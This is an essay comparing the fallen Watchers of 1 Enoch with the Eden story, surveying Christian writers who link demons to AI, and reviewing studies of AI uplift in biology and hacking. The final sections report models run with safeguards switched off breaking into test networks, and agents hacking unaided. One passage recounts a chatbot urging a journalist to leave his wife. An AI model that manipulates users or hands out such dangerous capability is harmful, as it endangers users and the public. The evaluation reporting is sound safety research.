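| What is the remedy? | None, though God clothes the couple | Imprisonment, a flood and a final judgment that cleanses the earth |

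The serpent persuades the woman that eating the fruit is safe, but she gets the knowledge from the fruit rather than from the serpent's teaching. Asael teaches people to work metal, a skill they can then use themselves and teach to others. The only craft in Genesis 3 is making clothes, and God improves on the couple's own attempt.

The humans' guilt also differs between the two stories. Adam and Eve disobey an order they have heard, so they would have done wrong even if the fruit had taught them nothing. Asael's pupils break no order given to them in the story, so their fault, if they have one, lies in what they make and do.

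The Eden story explains why people die and have to work for their food, but is less clear about why they do wrong. Cain murders his brother in the next chapter, yet God has just told him he can master sin, and nobody blames Cain's parents. The Watchers story, by contrast, shows how harm passes from one party to the next.

Christians later read Genesis 3:15 as promising a remedy for evil. In the verse, God tells the serpent that the woman's offspring will strike its head, and Christians took the offspring to be Christ. Originally, the verse may only have explained why people and snakes hate each other.

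*The Myth of the Watchers* points out that creation is good in the Enochic account, as it is in Genesis 1, and that the Watchers "are not evil from the beginning". In both the Eden and Watchers stories, something attractive leads to the offence. The woman in Genesis 3:6 sees that the tree is good and takes its fruit, and the sons of God in Genesis 6:2 see that the women are beautiful and take wives. Both verses use the same Hebrew words for "see", "good" and "take".

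The fruit's knowledge may also be a heavenly secret, like the ones Asael gave away. In many English Bibles the serpent promises that the couple will be like God, but USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 3*, the American Catholic bishops' online text, has "like gods, who know good and evil". The Hebrew word *elohim* allows either. The translation "gods" and God's own phrase "one of us" suggest that the couple learned something that heavenly beings in general know.

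### Eden in 1 Enoch

*The Book of the Watchers* refers to the Eden story in chapter 32, where Enoch travels far to the east and sees the tree of wisdom from a distance. It is as tall as a fir, with leaves like a carob's, fruit like bunches of grapes, and a scent that carries a long way. When Enoch admires it, his guide (Gabriel in Nickelsburg's text, Raphael in the manuscripts) explains that Enoch's "father of old" and "mother of old" ate from it and learned wisdom (32:6). Their eyes opened, they knew that they were naked, and they had to leave the garden.

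Gabriel does not mention a serpent, a ban, a curse or death. The tree has a more favorable name than in Genesis, and according to 32:3 the holy ones eat its fruit and "learn great wisdom", so it is ordinary food for angels. The expulsion implies that the couple did something wrong, but someone who knew only this version would not guess that they had damaged the human race. The author may have kept the reminder short because he expected readers to know Genesis, but nobody else in chapters 1 to 36 blames Adam or Eve for anything either, while the Watchers' crimes fill eleven chapters.

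Earlier, in chapters 24 and 25, Enoch sees another tree on the mountain where God will sit when he visits the earth. Michael says that "no flesh has the right to touch it" until the great judgment. Then God will have it moved beside his house, and its fruit will feed the chosen, who will live long lives like their ancestors. Michael never calls it the tree of life, but it does much the same thing. Genesis gives no end to the ban on the tree of life, whereas the ban in 1 Enoch lasts only until the judgment, so the righteous will get back some of what Adam and Eve lost.

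Chapter 22 complicates the idea that evil began with the Watchers. There Enoch hears a dead man's spirit crying out for justice, and Raphael identifies it as the spirit of Abel, whom Cain murdered. The Watchers came down in the days of Jared, five generations after Adam (6:6), so Cain killed Abel long before Asael taught people to make swords. The Book of the Watchers therefore explains how evil spread across the earth better than it explains the first evil act. VanderKam's *1 Enoch, Enochic Motifs, and Enoch in Early Christian Literature* (1996) similarly describes the story as an explanation for the "phenomenal increase of evil" before the flood.

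The Book of Parables joins the two stories. In 69:6, as Reed quotes it, Gadreel, the angel who taught weapons, also "led astray Eve". This puts an angel behind the first disobedience as well as the first weapons. The verse does not mention the serpent, so Gadreel may have spoken through it, been the serpent himself, or replaced it.

Eve lived generations before Jared, so either Gadreel went wrong before the other angels came down or the author was not thinking about dates. Coblentz Bautch (2007), in *Adamic Traditions in the Parables*, asked what the verse owes to traditions about Adam. A single clause in a list of angels is weak evidence for a worked-out theory, but other Jews had similar ideas at about this time. The Wisdom of Solomon, a Jewish book written in Greek, says that death entered the world through the devil's envy (2:24).

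### Paul and the first Christian readers

After the opening chapters of Genesis, the Hebrew Bible says almost nothing about Adam's disobedience. Jewish writers took much more interest in it in the first century CE, especially after the Romans destroyed the Jerusalem temple in 70. In 4 Ezra, written around 100, Ezra asks Adam what he has done and complains that the fall was not Adam's alone but his descendants' too. But 2 Baruch, from about the same time, replies in effect that each person has been his own Adam. Both books trace the trouble back to Adam, but they disagree about whether his descendants inherited it.

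Paul had already used Adam in his letter to the Romans, in the 50s. In Romans 5:12 sin comes into the world through one man, and death comes through sin. Paul needs Adam for a comparison with Christ. One man's disobedience made many people sinners, and one man's obedience will make many righteous (5:19). The two hundred Watchers would not fit this comparison between two men. Paul doesn't mention them or the serpent in this passage, though he was concerned about angels elsewhere. In 1 Corinthians 11:10 he tells women to cover their heads "because of the angels", and Tertullian thought he meant the ones who had lusted after women.

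Romans 5 did not drive out the Watchers. For more than a century after Paul, Christian writers treated them as a fact of history:

- Justin Martyr, writing around 155 to 161, used them to explain pagan religion. Demons frightened people into worshipping them, and the Greek gods were really these angels and their children.
- Athenagoras told the emperors that the angels had free will. He said he had the story from "the prophets", who probably included Enoch.
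- Bardaisan, a Christian from Edessa in Syria, or one of his pupils, argued that angels could not have sinned with women unless they had free will.
- Irenaeus, bishop of Lyon, summarized the faith that he said churches held all over the world. In it Christ will send the angels who transgressed into everlasting fire.

Irenaeus also made more of Adam than any Christian before him, presenting Christ as the man who put right what Adam had done. He evidently saw no conflict between the stories of Eden and the Watchers, and Tertullian did not either. Tertullian's *On the Apparel of Women* attacks the jewellery and make-up that the angels introduced, but it opens by telling every woman that she is an Eve, and that the Son of God had to die because of what Eve did.

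Gnostics went further and merged the stories. They belonged to religious movements that saw the material world as the work of a lesser power. According to the scholar Gedaliahu Stroumsa, whom VanderKam follows, they traced evil to a series of sexual sins by the world's maker and his assistants. Such versions may have made the angels' story less attractive to bishops, though this is a guess.

### How the Watchers lost their authority

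The rabbis were the first to reject the reading of the "sons of God" in Genesis as angels. In the second century CE, Shimon bar Yochai took them to be human and cursed anyone who translated the phrase literally. Later rabbis then had to explain why Genesis would give ordinary men that name. In Genesis Rabbah, a commentary that Reed quotes, two rabbis suggest that the men lived long lives without trouble or suffering. Another adds that a long life gave people time to work out the cycles of the calendar, an explanation that leaves no role for Kokabel and the other angels who taught about the heavens.

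The rabbis usually explained wrongdoing by the "evil inclination", an urge that everyone has and can resist. They did not replace the angels with a doctrine of inherited guilt. When the fallen angels returned to Jewish storytelling in the Middle Ages, storytellers fitted them to this idea. In the twelfth-century *Chronicle of Yerahmeel*, Shemhazai and Azael boast to God that they would behave better on earth than people do. God warns them that the evil inclination would rule them too, but lets them go down, and it does rule them. Evil is therefore already on earth when the angels arrive, whereas in the Book of the Watchers they bring it.

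Christians gave up the book more slowly, as a 2007 review of Reed's *Fallen Angels* notes. Tertullian was already defending it in about 200. He knew that some Christians rejected it because Jews did not accept it, and he supposed they also doubted that a book from before the flood could have survived. He answered that Noah could have remembered the preaching of Enoch, his great-grandfather, or that the Holy Spirit could have restored the text. He also argued that Christians should keep the book because Enoch had spoken about Christ, which he thought was reason enough for Jews to reject it, and he added that Jude had quoted it.

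Origen's changing opinion shows that the book lost authority within one lifetime. In Alexandria in about 225, he cited Enoch as a prophet to support a philosophical point. In his commentary on John he was more careful, adding "if any one chooses to accept that book as sacred". Later he said that the Jews did not treat it as authoritative. By about 248, when he lived in Palestine, he wrote that the churches did not generally consider it divine.

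Origen's last comment answered Celsus, a pagan critic who had tried to turn the story against Christians. Celsus argued that if Jesus was an angel sent from heaven, he was not the first, because Christians also believed that sixty or seventy angels had come down, turned bad and ended up in chains underground, where their tears supposedly fed hot springs. Origen replied that most hot springs are fresh water and tears are salty. He had good reason to distance himself from a book that an opponent could use this way.

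Augustine, the North African bishop who did most to shape Western Christian teaching about sin, completed the shift to the Eden story in the early fifth century. He accepted from Jude that Enoch had written something inspired, but he thought the surviving books were too old to trust and suspected that they were, in the translation Anna Della Subin quotes, "rather counterfeit than true". Although he took the sons of God in Genesis 6 to be human, he still believed in giants and fallen angels. In *The City of God*, the angels fall through pride before Adam sins, and one of them uses the serpent to speak to Eve. This account explained the origin of evil without the Watchers.

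Augustine's doctrine of original sin made Adam's act far more serious than it is in Genesis. He held that all human beings were present in Adam when Adam sinned, so they are born guilty as well as mortal, and even babies need baptism. He relied partly on a Latin translation of Romans 5:12 in which all people sinned "in" Adam. The Greek more naturally means that death spread to everyone "because" everyone sinned. With inherited guilt, the Eden story could now explain why evil is everywhere, as the Watchers story had done.

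### Whether the Adam story suited rulers better

In an essay on the Book of Enoch for the magazine *TANK*, Della Subin gives a theological reason for the change: Jesus's death makes less sense as a remedy for Adam's sin if angels brought evil into the world. She also suggests that Enoch was less useful for governing people because it "appears to exonerate mankind". In the readings of Genesis that spread as Christian political authority took shape, human beings are criminals by nature and need punishment and control.

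Augustine's writings give some support to the idea that an emperor could find his view of human nature convenient. In *The City of God* he says that God meant people to rule over animals, not over one another, and that slavery is a punishment for sin. He also defended the use of imperial force against the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa.

The dates fit less well, because the book had lost most of its standing before any Christian ruler could have benefited. Bar Yochai had no state to run and lived under Rome, which had crushed Jewish revolts. Origen reported the churches' doubts more than sixty years before Constantine legalized Christianity, and was soon tortured under the emperor Decius.

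It is also unclear whether the Watchers story was bad for social control. Tertullian used it to argue that unmarried women should wear veils, since their beauty had tempted even angels. "So perilous a face, then, ought to be shaded," he wrote. A king had more reason to dislike other parts of 1 Enoch, such as the Book of Parables, where God punishes "the kings and the mighty". But Christians kept Daniel and Revelation, which treat kings about as harshly.

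The theological explanation also has a weakness, because Irenaeus and Tertullian believed in both Adam's sin and the Watchers without apparent difficulty. The objections that Origen and Augustine recorded were mostly about whether the book was genuine and whether Jews and churches accepted it. People still raise those objections. David Wilber, in The Christian Post's *Why the book of Enoch is not Scripture* (2026), argues that the book never belonged to the Jewish canon, noting that Josephus counted 22 sacred books and did not mention Enoch. He also objects that the Book of Parables makes Enoch the Messiah, but neither argument concerns government or the Watchers.

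The best-attested reason for 1 Enoch's decline is doubt about its origin. Its conflict with Christian teaching about Christ's death probably mattered more after Augustine made inherited guilt central. The Adam story's political usefulness may help explain why it stayed dominant in western Europe, but Enoch's decline did not require it. The Greek-speaking churches also dropped Enoch, and Byzantine emperors governed for centuries without Augustine's doctrine of inherited guilt. Ethiopian Christians kept the book as scripture alongside Genesis, and Christian monarchs ruled there, with interruptions, from the fourth century until 1974.

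## Writers who connect the Watchers with AI

A few Christian writers have used the Watchers, or demons more generally, to explain artificial intelligence (AI). They make two claims. The literal claim is that evil spirits exist and act through technology today. The analogy is that AI, like the Watchers, is a powerful non-human teacher of skills that people can't handle safely.

The analogy and the literal claim don't depend on each other. A reader who doesn't believe in angels can accept the analogy, just as a reader can compare an inventor to Prometheus without believing in Zeus. Someone who believes that demons use AI to spread lies could still see no likeness between AI and Asael. The literal claim needs some reason to think that spirits are at work, while the analogy needs evidence that AI passes on dangerous skills. A writer who doesn't separate the two can make a resemblance look like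 proof of demons.

Few essays or sermons mention both the Watchers and AI, and those that do are by a religious author, a pastor and an anonymous blogger, not biblical scholars. In her *TANK* essay, Della Subin promises to consider how Enoch's account of evil "might resonate today", but she doesn't mention AI. Her modern examples are a rumour that Nephilim had appeared at a Miami mall on New Year's Day 2024 and a theory that the United States invaded Iraq to recover the body of one.

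### Giants, hybrids and the "Merge"

Grayson Quay makes the fullest comparison, in Catholic Exchange's *What Biblical Giants Can Teach Us about the Transhumanist Movement* (2025). Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome natural human limits, including death. Quay thinks the movement is spiritual at root. He says that demons, whom he calls "literal disembodied entities", have intervened in history to tempt people into becoming like them. He believes the Nephilim were half demon and half human, and calls them "the original transhumans".

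Quay then says the story of the giants "isn't too far off" from the "Merge", a joining of people with AI that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined. In Quay's description, people connect themselves to bodiless superintelligences. The union produces superior beings and gives them technologies they could not have developed alone, which they use to gain power over nature and over everyone who hasn't merged. Quay's other example is the transhumanist Martine Rothblatt, who hopes that people will upload their minds, fall in love with AIs and have children made of "pure code".

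Quay claims that demons literally fathered the Nephilim, but he only compares AI to those demons.

Quay's comparison relies more on the angels' marriages than on their lessons. In it, the merged humans correspond to the giants and receive the new technology. In chapters 7 and 8 of 1 Enoch, however, the Watchers teach women and men, and the giants do their damage by eating. Verse 10:7 gives Quay a little support, since it mentions a mystery that the Watchers taught "their sons".

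An American evangelical circle had already taken up the Watchers' marriages to human women. *Secularizing Demons* (O'Donnell, 2016) studied the writings of Thomas Horn and a loose network of authors around him. Since 2012, they had helped run a yearly prophecy conference with 1,000 tickets. Horn expected new science to produce hybrids of angels, humans, animals and plants, which he called Nephilim. He thought the Watchers had sinned by leaving the place God assigned to them. In his circle's view, genetic engineers repeat this sin by mixing species and will bring on a similar punishment. Horn suggested that the Mark of the Beast, the sign that followers of God's enemy carry in the Book of Revelation, might be a genetic change that would make people partly animal and so beyond salvation.

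O'Donnell interprets all this as an attempt to explain why religion has lost ground in modern society. Horn's circle treats the struggles of spirits as the real cause of events, and science and politics as surface appearances. That makes the theory almost impossible to refute, since its supporters can fit any new invention into it. Horn's circle also shows that some people apply the Watchers story literally to technology. But they fear altered bodies, which is a different worry from a machine that teaches people things.

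### Demons as teachers of technology

In *The Art and Science of Technomancy*, an episode of their podcast *The Lord of Spirits*, the Orthodox priests Damick and De Young (2023) are more interested in what the Watchers taught. They mention AI only in their opening jokes, where Andrew Damick tells listeners who wonder whether it will take over to try another podcast.

Stephen De Young counts any product of know-how as technology, including a rock that someone picks up to build a wall. He contrasts the Babylonian sages, whose wisdom brought glory to kings, with the wicked spirits who reveal the arts in 1 Enoch and Jubilees. He says Cain's descendants received these arts, although the Book of the Watchers doesn't identify Asael's pupils as descendants of Cain.

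De Young makes the literal claim firmly about the distant past but only tentatively about modern machines. He says a burst of new inventions doesn't mean that demons turned up and "cut a deal with somebody". Damick adds that inventors often just tinker or build on earlier work. De Young does suspect a spiritual influence behind the choice of targets for the atomic bombs, but says it was less direct than in the ancient stories.

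De Young also denies that any such knowledge is forbidden forever. He argues that it is forbidden because of the circumstances, and Damick points out that a sixteen-year-old may know things that a six-year-old shouldn't. On this view, the tree in Eden was good, but humanity wasn't mature enough for its fruit. Metalworking was also good in itself, but people who weren't ready for it made weapons. Clement of Alexandria held a similar view of the angels' secrets, and 1 Enoch supports De Young's view no more than it supports Clement's.

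De Young concludes from this that people should judge a technology by its main effect on whole communities, not by the good use one person finds for it, and should move away from it if that effect is bad. He admits that recommending this over the internet is awkward. Neither priest applies this rule to AI.

Pastor Vlad's *A Dark Spiritual Side of ChatGPT?* discusses the Watchers' lessons alongside AI. After discussing brain implants and the Mark of the Beast, it recalls that fallen angels taught people metalworking, cosmetics and sorcery, and treats all three as forms of technology. An anonymous blog post, *Ancient Warnings and Modern Ethical Dilemmas* (2024), instead likens human beings to the Watchers, because they now have AI, nuclear technology and genetic engineering and may lack the moral training to use them well. If that comparison is right, AI is one of the forbidden arts rather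 than the teacher, and people bear the guilt.

### Summoning spirits or giving them bodies

Paul Kingsnorth, a novelist and former pagan who became an Orthodox Christian, treats the link between demons and AI as literal. The introduction to *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, a 2025 Christianity Today interview about his book *Against the Machine*, sums up his view as "AI not as invention, but as invocation". Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, quotes him at length in Mere Orthodoxy. Kingsnorth reasons that if demons exist and want to draw people away from God, they will work through technology because it is the best way to get attention. He calls the building of AI a "Faust-like summoning", after the scholar in German legend who makes a pact with the devil. He describes a great mind forming from everything people pour into it, whether or not they consent, with the internet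 as its nervous system.

Neither Shutt's quotations nor the interview's introduction mentions Enoch. The plot is also different, because a magician summons a spirit, whereas the Watchers came down uninvited.

Kingsnorth's argument also begins with the belief that demons are active, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that. It is too broad even for believers, because printing and radio got people's attention too. Christianity Today adds that the engineers who build AI systems admit they don't fully understand them. That is a good reason for caution, but few people attribute the weather or the economy to spirits, though nobody fully understands those either.

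Townhead and Florence, writing for the website *The Symbolic World*, discuss the modern word "egregore", which comes from the Greek for "wakeful", the name for the Watchers in the Greek text. Nineteenth-century occultists used the word for a spirit that a group creates to serve it. Later writers extended it to a being that emerges, without anyone intending it, from a mass movement such as Nazism. More recently, the commentator BJ Campbell has applied it to social networks, where moral rules keep changing although no person or algorithm seems to decide them.

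Townhead and Florence mostly side with Jonathan Pageau, who makes videos about Christian symbolism and denies that people can create such beings. He thinks the spirits already exist and human organisations give them bodies. The article quotes a passage on Tibetan magic that illustrates this idea. If someone digs a pond and connects it to a river, fish will swim in, but the digger didn't make the fish. Pageau therefore compares the giants of 1 Enoch with corporations, cities, armies and the internet.

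Townhead and Florence don't mention AI. A reader could easily add AI to Pageau's list, but would then have to accept that a rebel angel may be behind it. Campbell's use of the word doesn't require angels. It is worrying enough that a system can have effects none of its makers chose.

*Demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, an essay in Anglican Ink, uses demons only as a comparison and doesn't suggest that they operate the machines. It draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who described demons as minds without bodies that can act on the material world. Its author, who has taught a seminar on angels, demons and AI, thinks that old accounts of how demons manipulate people can show how AI puts pressure on human thought. The essay owes little to 1 Enoch, since Aquinas's demons rebelled as soon as God made them, out of a desire for their own glory, whereas the Watchers rebelled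 because they wanted wives.

| Writer | Main story or source | Technology discussed | What spirits do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quay | The giants | A merger of people and AI | Tempt people to become like them |
| Horn's circle, as O'Donnell describes it | The Watchers and Babel | Mostly genetic engineering | Direct history from behind the scenes |
| Damick and De Young | The Watchers and Cain's family | Technology in general | Influence some decisions |
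| Kingsnorth, as Shutt quotes him | Faust | AI and the internet | Enter the world through technology |
| Townhead and Florence | The Watchers | Corporations, armies, the internet | Act through human organisations |
| Anglican Ink | Aquinas's demons | AI | No claim about AI |

None of these writers fully develops the analogy in which AI teaches dangerous arts. Quay comes closest, but in his essay only people who merge with AI gain the new powers. Little writing so far supports the stronger form of the analogy, in which anyone can be a pupil.

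### A tool has no will

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Shutt quotes, argues that there is no AI. He thinks the word "intelligence" has turned a tool into a mythical creature, when the technology is really a new way for people to collaborate. De Young makes a similar point about phones. He says that a phone listening to its owner no more acts by itself than a hammer drives a nail by itself, and that the person who wrote the software is responsible. If AI is a tool in this sense, it can't be a Watcher, because the Watchers desired, planned and swore an oath.

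Shutt replies that Lanier may be right about the technology and still be wrong about the danger, because "a spiritual intelligence" could be using the tool. This preserves the literal claim but weakens the analogy, since the demons are now the Watchers and AI is only their tool. A demon could presumably use a hammer too, so the reply also makes AI no different in principle from any other tool.

Shutt offers evidence that AI is special. Altman has spoken of feeling "vertigo" about it, and reporters have found that people who work on it have nightmares. Shutt notes that people who build electric cars don't share nightmares about them. In 2022 an artist's image generator kept producing the same tormented woman, sometimes in scenes too gruesome to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted him to leave his wife. Shutt also says that most fears about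 AI, from student cheating to faked videos, involve deception, which he sees as the work of the "Father of Lies".

Each of these facts has a more ordinary explanation. Stephen Marche said of the image that data have their own monsters. Ezra Klein said that Roose wanted the chatbot to get weird, and that the chatbot drew on human fears about AI to do so. People deceived one another long before computers. The developers' unease is better evidence that they think they are building something powerful. Shutt admits that none of these experiences shows on its own that dark powers are involved, and that nobody is likely to find out before the end of the world whether Kingsnorth is right.

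A better reply to Lanier is that teaching doesn't require a will. The inscribed rock that Cainan finds in Jubilees has no will, but it passes on the forbidden art as well as an angel could. A hammer, by contrast, can't explain how to make another hammer. Lanier's objection is stronger on the question of blame. God punishes the Watchers because they chose to do wrong, and if AI can't choose, the blame must fall on the people who made it or used it.

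### Babel as a closer story

Shutt himself compares AI with the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people who share one language build a city and a tower reaching to heaven, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language and scatters them. Shutt imagines the tower's foreman agreeing with Altman that all lasting human progress comes from science and technology. He contrasts the builders, who try to get a great name and protection by their own work, with Abram, to whom God promises both as a gift in the next chapter. Shutt also brings in demons from elsewhere in the Bible, mainly from Isaiah 14, where Israel mocks a fallen king of Babylon. He thinks the taunt extends to Satan as the power behind such kings. He also finds a hint in Ephesians 6:12, where Paul says that Christians are fighting cosmic powers and not flesh and blood.

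Shutt's essay suggests a good case that Babel fits AI better than the Watchers do, though he doesn't argue this himself or mention Enoch or Genesis 6. People make AI out of human writing, with human money, and often for glory. No one comes down from heaven to give it to them. The comparison with Babel doesn't need demons either, since Genesis 11 doesn't mention any.

Babel fits AI less well after the technology has been built, because nobody learns anything from the tower. The punishments differ too. O'Donnell observes that God takes away the builders' means of working together at Babel, while the Watchers' descent leads to a flood that destroys nearly all life. Babel is therefore a good model for someone who mainly fears the ambition of AI companies, but not for someone who fears what strangers will learn from their products.

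Other writers compare AI to the story of Eden instead. Good Faith Media's *AI and the Ancient Quest to be Like God* draws on Genesis 3 and argues that the serpent offered more than information. By eating the fruit, Adam and Eve seized independence and tried to define reality apart from God. On that reading, the danger of AI would lie less in any particular skill than in the wish to do without God.

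### A book outside most Bibles

Most Christians don't accept 1 Enoch as scripture, so they may see no reason to let it guide their thinking about AI. The Christian Post's article against adding the book to the Bible still recommends reading it. Some people who take the Watchers literally hold a similar view. Sharon Gilbert, a writer in Horn's circle, had warned that altering human DNA would fulfil an ancient desire of the fallen angels. Yet the Gilbert House Fellowship says in the *Who is the Son of Man?* episode of Giants, Gods & Dragons (2026) that the book is outside the Bible "for good reason". One reason is that chapter 71 may identify Enoch as the Son of Man, a title Jesus used for himself. The fellowship studies the book anyway because some New Testament doctrines first appear in it.

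The objection does little to weaken the analogy. The story has to fit, but it doesn't need religious authority, and people accept comparisons to *Frankenstein* even though it isn't scripture.

Whether 1 Enoch is scripture matters more for the literal claim. Christians can find angels who sin in Jude and 2 Peter, and hostile spirits in Ephesians. But neither those books nor Genesis 6 describes angels teaching people to make weapons or read omens, so a believer has to rely on 1 Enoch, Jubilees or the later writers who used them. Ethiopian Orthodox Christians, whose Bible includes 1 Enoch, can hold on scriptural authority that angels once taught people to make swords, though the book doesn't connect any angel with AI.

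## How AI systems pass on dangerous skills

Comparing AI to the Watchers makes sense only if AI passes on dangerous skills. Researchers test this by measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do something dangerous, compared with the tools that person already had. Usually one group works with AI and the internet, while another has only the internet. The second group gets the internet because a chatbot adds very little if it only repeats what anyone can find online. Uplift is the first group's success rate divided by the second's, so 1 means that the AI made no difference and 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

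AI could pass on a dangerous skill by repeating what someone has already written, coaching a beginner through steps that written instructions leave out, or discovering something new. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or harm. For example, methods for growing viruses can be used to make both vaccines and weapons.

Three recent studies compared people with and without AI and got quite different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial run for the UK government's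 AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | About 5% correct with the internet, over 17% with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 6.6% finished the core tasks with the internet, 5.2% with AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of mixed skill | Simulated cyberattacks | Mostly no significant difference |

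### Answering questions on a computer

The novices in the computer study had up to 13 hours for the longest problems and could consult several AI models. Accuracy was slightly more than three times as high with AI. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made the novices "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure compares odds.

The study also compared novices with experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing practical problems in virus research, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. Still, in an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, a leading model working alone beat 94% of expert virologists on the same test, even on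 questions in the experts' own specialties.

Novices using AI often did worse than the AI did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. People who relied more on the AI's suggestions tended to do better, so some of those who relied on them less probably rejected correct answers.

AI did not help participants with one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants did not have to search for the paper. If they are right, AI helps with such a problem mainly by finding the right document, and people who already have it don't need that help. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

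A high score on these tests doesn't mean that someone could make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, notes that the Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a whole project.

### Working in a laboratory

Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could make up for a lack of it. In the summer of 2025, their participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on tasks that resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI with its safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the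 staff who judged their work didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it. The AI users did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but the gap just missed statistical significance. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated about a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a very large effect is unlikely, but the AI could have helped a fair amount or hindered people slightly.

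The trial was too small to give a more precise result. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only about 6% did. At that rate, one or two lucky participants could change the result, as Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Such studies also go out of date quickly. This one took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models.

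Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that so few people finished because of bad advice from AI as well as lack of practice. They reread the participants' chats and notebooks for a task that begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that requires only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. That figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. But the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

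Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection, since the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But hardly anyone completed the core tasks, and the trial didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

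Studies disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two trials from 2024 found no significant uplift. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, tested newer models and measured an uplift of 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 with Claude Opus 4. The tasks differed and some groups were tiny, so these figures suggest a trend but can't establish its size.

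### Hacking, with and without a human

Hacking needs no laboratory, so a novice can act on AI advice immediately. Even so, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped participants only a little between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest simulated attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, where AI seems to have given them basic skills and a reason to keep going.

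That result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs by itself. With models that were public in April 2026, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

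Both the models and the way people used them had improved. In the first trial, people had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, whereas the agent did the work itself. An agent's user gets the result without learning the skill, so studies that measure only how well AI teaches people will miss this danger.

The challenges in both studies had no active defenders, which makes them easier than many real targets. Agents have since completed harder challenges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run.

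Studies of hacking contests differ on who benefits most from AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a contest of 1,078 teams in which AI greatly helped experienced teams but helped weak ones less. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), however, 64% of participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI earned intermediate to high scores. Of those who knew little about either, 85% completed one challenge at most. This suggests that skill with AI may matter more than skill at hacking. The larger contest is a poor test of that idea because its teams were not a random sample of AI users.

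### The attack on HAWK

All these studies concern skills that some people already have. But in July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that no expert had found. It targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

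Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, found the weakness in HAWK. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found that way.

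Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together, reading published research and running experiments. One dropped the crucial idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

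The attack cuts HAWK's effective key length roughly in half. Each extra bit of key length doubles an attacker's work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original level of security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

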